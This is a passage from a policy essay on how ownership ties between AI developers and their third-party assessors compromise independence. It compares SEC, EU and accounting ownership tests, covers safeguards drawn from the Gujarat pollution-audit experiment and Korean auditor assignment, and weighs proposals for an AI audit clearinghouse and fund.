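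Ownership can also change during an assessment. Under the SEC's (2021) rule for company audits, if a client's merger creates a forbidden tie, the audit firm remains independent only if it complied with the rules beforehand, has procedures for tracking its clients' mergers, and deals with the tie promptly. An AI assessor could easily adopt the same procedure.

### One case under four tests

Suppose a holding company owns 40 per cent of an AI developer's shares, which is enough to control it because the other shareholders are small and scattered. The holding company also owns 12 per cent of an assessor, and the developer owns another 8 per cent. Each share carries one vote.

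The holding company's cash-flow share in the assessor is 12% + 0.40 × 8% = 15.2%. The holding company controls 12% + 8% = 20% of the votes, because it decides how the developer votes its 8%.

No law applies any of the following tests to AI assessors. In the table, the assessor takes the place of a rating agency under the EU rule and of an audit firm under the US rule.

| Test | Threshold | Holding company's position | Result |
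|---|---|---|---|
| Majority control | More than 50% of the votes | 20% | No control |
| Accounting presumption | 20% of the votes | 20% | Significant influence, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| EU rule for rating agencies | 10% of both the agency and the rated company | At least 12% and 40% | The agency may not rate the developer |
| US audit rule | Any direct investment by the client or its parent | 8% and 12% | The auditor is not independent |

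Under the majority test, the holding company does not control the assessor. This could be misleading if few other shareholders vote. The holding company has 20 per cent of the shares, so it can win a vote alone if fewer than a quarter of the remaining shares are voted.

Accountants use the 20 per cent line to decide whether an investor should report part of another company's profits as its own. At that level they presume the investor has significant influence, meaning a say in the company's policies without control of them. Journal of Accountancy's *Untangling client affiliates* gives stakes of 30 and 40 per cent as examples. The holding company barely reaches the line, and only because the developer's 8 per cent counts in full. Anyone who mistakenly used the cash-flow share of 15.2 per cent would find no significant influence.

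The holding company exceeds both thresholds of the EU bar even without the developer's shares.

The US audit rule is the strictest here. An auditor is not independent if an audit client has, or has agreed to acquire, any direct investment in the audit firm. The developer's 8 per cent stake therefore breaks the rule, as would a single share. The client's parent also counts as an audit client, so the holding company's 12 per cent stake breaks the rule too. The rule also disqualifies an audit firm if the client's officers or directors own more than 5 per cent of the firm.

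The results differ because the tests serve different purposes. A majority test identifies who can give orders, and the accounting presumption helps to prepare accounts. The EU rule is meant for investors with money on both sides, while the US rule bars clients from making any investment in their audit firms. Small changes to the case can therefore alter one result without affecting the others.

| Change to the case | Holding company's votes | Accounting presumption | EU rule | US audit rule |
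|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sells its 8% to strangers | 12% | No significant influence | Ban | Not independent |
| The holding company sells its 12% to strangers | 8% | No significant influence | Disclosure | Not independent |
| A small sister company buys the whole 20% | 20% | Significant influence | Ban | Unclear |

The last row shows a weakness in the US rule. Suppose the holding company moves the whole 20 per cent stake in the assessor into a small catering company that it wholly owns. The catering company is then a sister company of the developer, and a sister company counts as an affiliate only if both it and the audited company are material to their common parent. A small catering company is immaterial to a large group, so on a literal reading no audit client directly owns shares in the assessor. The holding company still controls 20 per cent of the assessor's votes, and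 its cash-flow share has risen from 15.2 to 20 per cent.

Earlier rules would have caught this because, according to the Federal Register's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020), they covered even sister companies that were not material to the parent. The change took effect in June 2021 and presumably spares auditors from tracking every small company in a large group. The SEC can still use its general standard, under which an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality. But for AI assessors, the size of the company that holds the shares matters much less than the owner's stake in the developer.

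A sensible rule for AI could combine the two stricter tests. It would prohibit a developer, or anyone who controls it, from owning any part of its assessor, directly or through other companies. Other investors in both the developer and the assessor would face a percentage threshold, since a total ban would affect almost every large fund.

Accountants are still arguing about how far up the chain of ownership their own rules should go. Private equity funds have been buying into US accounting firms, and the profession's ethics committee published draft rules on such ownership in December 2025. By August 2026 the committee was working on a second draft and considering a ban on audit clients investing in their auditors, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*. The Virginia accountants' society (VSCPA) objected that the new definitions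 would need constant monitoring and subjective judgement, and feared that accounting firms would lose business because of restrictions tied to a fund's other companies (*Letter to PEEC on alternative practices structures exposure draft*). AI assessors backed by venture capital would face the same difficulties.

### What a safeguard can change

Several remedies exist for a known ownership tie. Most leave the owner's stake in place and are meant to reduce its influence.

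| Safeguard | What it changes | Could the owner still gain from a false pass? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Who may assess | No, if the ban covers the tie | Enforcement cases and statistics on ratings |
| Recusal | Which people decide | Yes | Little direct evidence |
| Internal separation | Who can give orders | Yes | Mixed studies of companies |
| Disclosure | What readers know | Yes | Laboratory experiments |
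| Assignment by a third party | Who chooses the assessor | Yes, if tied assessors remain eligible | A field experiment and Korean audit data |
| Central payment | Who pays the assessor | Yes | The same field experiment |
| Repeat checks | The chance of discovery | Yes, at greater risk | The same field experiment |
| Liability | The cost of discovery | Yes, but it gains less | Mainly theory |

No experiment has compared assessors under a ban on ownership ties with assessors without one. The closest evidence comes from Moody's, which favoured Berkshire's and Davis's companies only after the two investors became its shareholders. This suggests removing the tie would remove most of the bias. A ban is also fairly easy to enforce, as the Fitch case showed.

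Recusal works best when only one person has the conflict. A director who sits on the boards of both the assessor and the developer can leave the decision to the other directors. If the conflict comes from the parent company, recusal achieves little because every director answers to the same owner.

The evidence on internal separation is mixed. Separation may partly explain why News Corp's film critics were impartial, but Boeing's reorganisation still left room for retaliation. Separation probably works less well where it is more needed, when the owner has a lot to gain from the verdict.

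### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Disclosing who owns an assessor is cheap and lets readers decide whether to ignore a report from an assessor whose owner they distrust. It works only if readers discount the report by the right amount and the assessor does not become more biased because it has disclosed the tie.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the volunteers whose advisers had this conflict of interest learned how their adviser was paid.

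Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The volunteers discounted the advice after disclosure, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so disclosure made the volunteers' guesses worse and earned the advisers more money.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers expected readers to discount their advice and tried to compensate, and some felt that a warning had freed them from the duty to be fair. The researchers also found that readers discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. An affiliated assessor's report should therefore come with an outsider's report on the same system, not just a disclosure of ownership.

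Later work is more encouraging. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This is a good argument for publishing AI assessors' ownership ties, because a developer may decide not to buy a stake in its assessor if every future report would mention it. But an assessor cannot choose its parent company the way an adviser can decline a commission, so the benefit depends on whether the owner cares about the embarrassment.

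These experiments used small sums and mostly anonymous participants, whereas a certification company has a reputation to protect, so the effect may differ in size for certifiers. But investors also seem to have missed, or only partly corrected for, the bias in Moody's ratings and Korean analysts' reports.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence for assignment, central payment and repeat checks comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a reformed system, which ran for two years.

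The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Plants outside the reform reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
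- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The ordinary audit system was largely corrupt. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, with 73 per cent of readings just below it. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent of readings were above the limit and 19 per cent were just below it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

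The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the reform than at other plants, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

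The ordinary system had safeguards that resemble those in many AI proposals. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, an audit team could take on no more than 15 plants, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But the auditors knew that hardly anyone would check their readings, so even this severe penalty did little good.

The reform did not end the cheating. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

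The reform's main limitation for affiliated assessors is that it changed who selected and paid the auditors but not who owned them. A parent company that owned both the laboratory and its certifier would still gain when the laboratory passed, even if a central fund paid the certifier. The parent could also reimburse the certifier for any bonus it lost through inaccuracy. Only the repeat checks clearly address this problem, at least for tests that outsiders can rerun, because the affiliated assessor's result can then be compared with an independent one.

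### Korea's assigned auditors

South Korea has used a similar idea in auditing company accounts. Its regulator has long been able to choose the auditors of companies it thinks are likely to manipulate their profits. A reform that took effect in 2018 extended this to many other companies. Listed companies generally choose their own auditor for six years and must then accept the regulator's choice for three.

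*Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) compared Korean companies whose auditor was assigned by the regulator with companies that chose their own, using data from 1991 to 2000. Companies with an assigned auditor had lower discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and so is easy to inflate.

The comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because the regulator did not pick the companies at random. Managers who know the regulator suspects them may behave better whoever the auditor is. Still, these companies had more reason than most to inflate their profits, which makes the lower figure more impressive.

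Who chooses the auditor seems to matter more than whether the auditor changes. Korea once required listed companies to change auditors after six years but let them choose the new one. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees*, found that audit quality did not improve significantly under that rule, while fees rose. Several proposals for AI would also rotate assessors, but rotation will probably help little if a developer can replace one friendly firm with another.

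Assigning auditors also has drawbacks. A new auditor must learn the company's business, and a company that cannot choose another auditor has little power to bargain over the fee. Korean companies have complained about both. The Gujarat experiment avoided bargaining over fees by fixing the price. A fixed price would be harder to set for frontier AI, where the work may vary greatly between models, but an hourly rate and an independent estimate of the time required would limit overcharging.

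### How often would someone have to recheck?

The earlier incentive model can show how repeat checks and liability interact. If discovery costs the developer an amount D, the owner prefers an honest fail when the probability of discovery is greater than

dG / (aL + dD).

As before, the owner's cash-flow share is d = 0.30 in the developer and a in the assessor. A false pass earns the developer G = 100 million, and the assessor loses L = 150 million if the false pass is discovered.

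| Owner's cash-flow share in the assessor | Discovery costs the developer nothing | It costs the developer 200 million | It costs the developer 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 33 per cent | 20 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | No probability is high enough | 40 per cent | 18 per cent |

Suppose that a false pass already has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered. If outsiders also recheck one verdict in five, and a recheck always reaches the correct verdict, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent. That would deter an owner holding 60 per cent of the assessor even if the developer lost nothing.

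Repeat checks would not deter an owner with 10 per cent of the assessor unless discovery also cost the developer about 228 million. Repeat checks alone are therefore a poor remedy for chaebol-style ownership. Fining only the assessor would mainly hurt its other shareholders, so liability has to reach the developer, where the owner has more money invested.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how more than 20 German businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person. The association became the first TÜV, one of a family of German testing organisations. It belonged to the industry, but it had a direct financial reason to be strict, because a body that insures what it inspects loses money when it misses a fault. AI insurers might one day provide a similar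 incentive, although a catastrophe involving many customers at once would be difficult to insure.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, proposed combining several of these safeguards. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* calls on Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI audit firms, accredit them against minimum standards, provide stable funding for new firms, and assign auditors to audits. Developers that chose to join would pay for the system through fees.

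The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the technical work and a government clearinghouse to oversee them, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Political pressure could still reach the clearinghouse through the appointment of its leaders, but an official who wanted a particular result would also have to influence an outside firm.

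The clearinghouse proposal is a good way to stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor, but it would only partly solve the problem of common ownership. Suppose the clearinghouse drew at random from ten firms, one of which shared a parent with the developer. Each draw would have a 10 per cent chance of picking that sister company. With an audit every six months, the chance of this happening at least once in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. To prevent this, the clearinghouse would have to trace each firm's owners and exclude any firm tied to the developer from the draw.

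Voluntary membership is a larger weakness. A developer with its own certifier has the most to lose from random assignment, so it has good reason to stay out. Congress could require developers to join, or government departments could refuse to buy models that the clearinghouse does not cover.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar system without a government body. AI companies would pay into a fund that selects and pays assessors, contributing, for example, 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would pay about $10 million to $50 million. A non-profit would run the fund, but its start-up money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers. The developers could therefore lose control over individual contracts but keep some influence over the fund's rules.

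The plan also includes a protected channel for assessors to report attempted interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. This would help if a parent company gave direct orders, but much less if staff softened their findings without being asked.

### Would strict bans leave too few assessors?

Demand for assessors is rising quickly. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The six companies that signed the White House accord also need outside auditors by the end of December 2026. If only a few firms can do the work, excluding some of them could make audits late or superficial.

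Money alone may not end the shortage quickly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. On that view, a firm without a training data specialist, for example, could not properly audit a developer's work on training data.

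However, a ban on affiliated assessors removes fewer firms than the objection implies. Suppose six developers need auditors and eight firms are competent, but three of those firms each belong to a different one of these developers. If the rule only bars a firm from assessing its own group, three developers can choose from seven firms and the other three from all eight. If the rule also bars firms that belong to a competitor, every developer can choose from only five. One developer would then have no auditor if each firm can audit only one developer at a time.

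The case for flexibility is therefore stronger for competitors' stakes and experts' personal shareholdings. A specialist who owns shares in the developer could run technical tests while colleagues without shares interpreted the results. A firm in which a competitor holds a stake could assess a model jointly with an unconnected firm. Both arrangements are imperfect, but they keep scarce skills in use, and a regulator could withdraw the exceptions once more firms had entered the market.

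Better pay might also attract some of those firms. In Gujarat, auditors offered more capacity than the reformed system needed in both years, even though their work was checked much more closely. But those auditors already had licences and only had to take on more plants, while AI assessors have to compete with developers for staff.

The size of the assessor pool also depends on which ties count as disqualifying. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Regulators can check ownership, loans and employment against records, but a test of beliefs or social circles would be much harder to apply fairly and could exclude many of the researchers who took up AI safety before companies had to pay for it.
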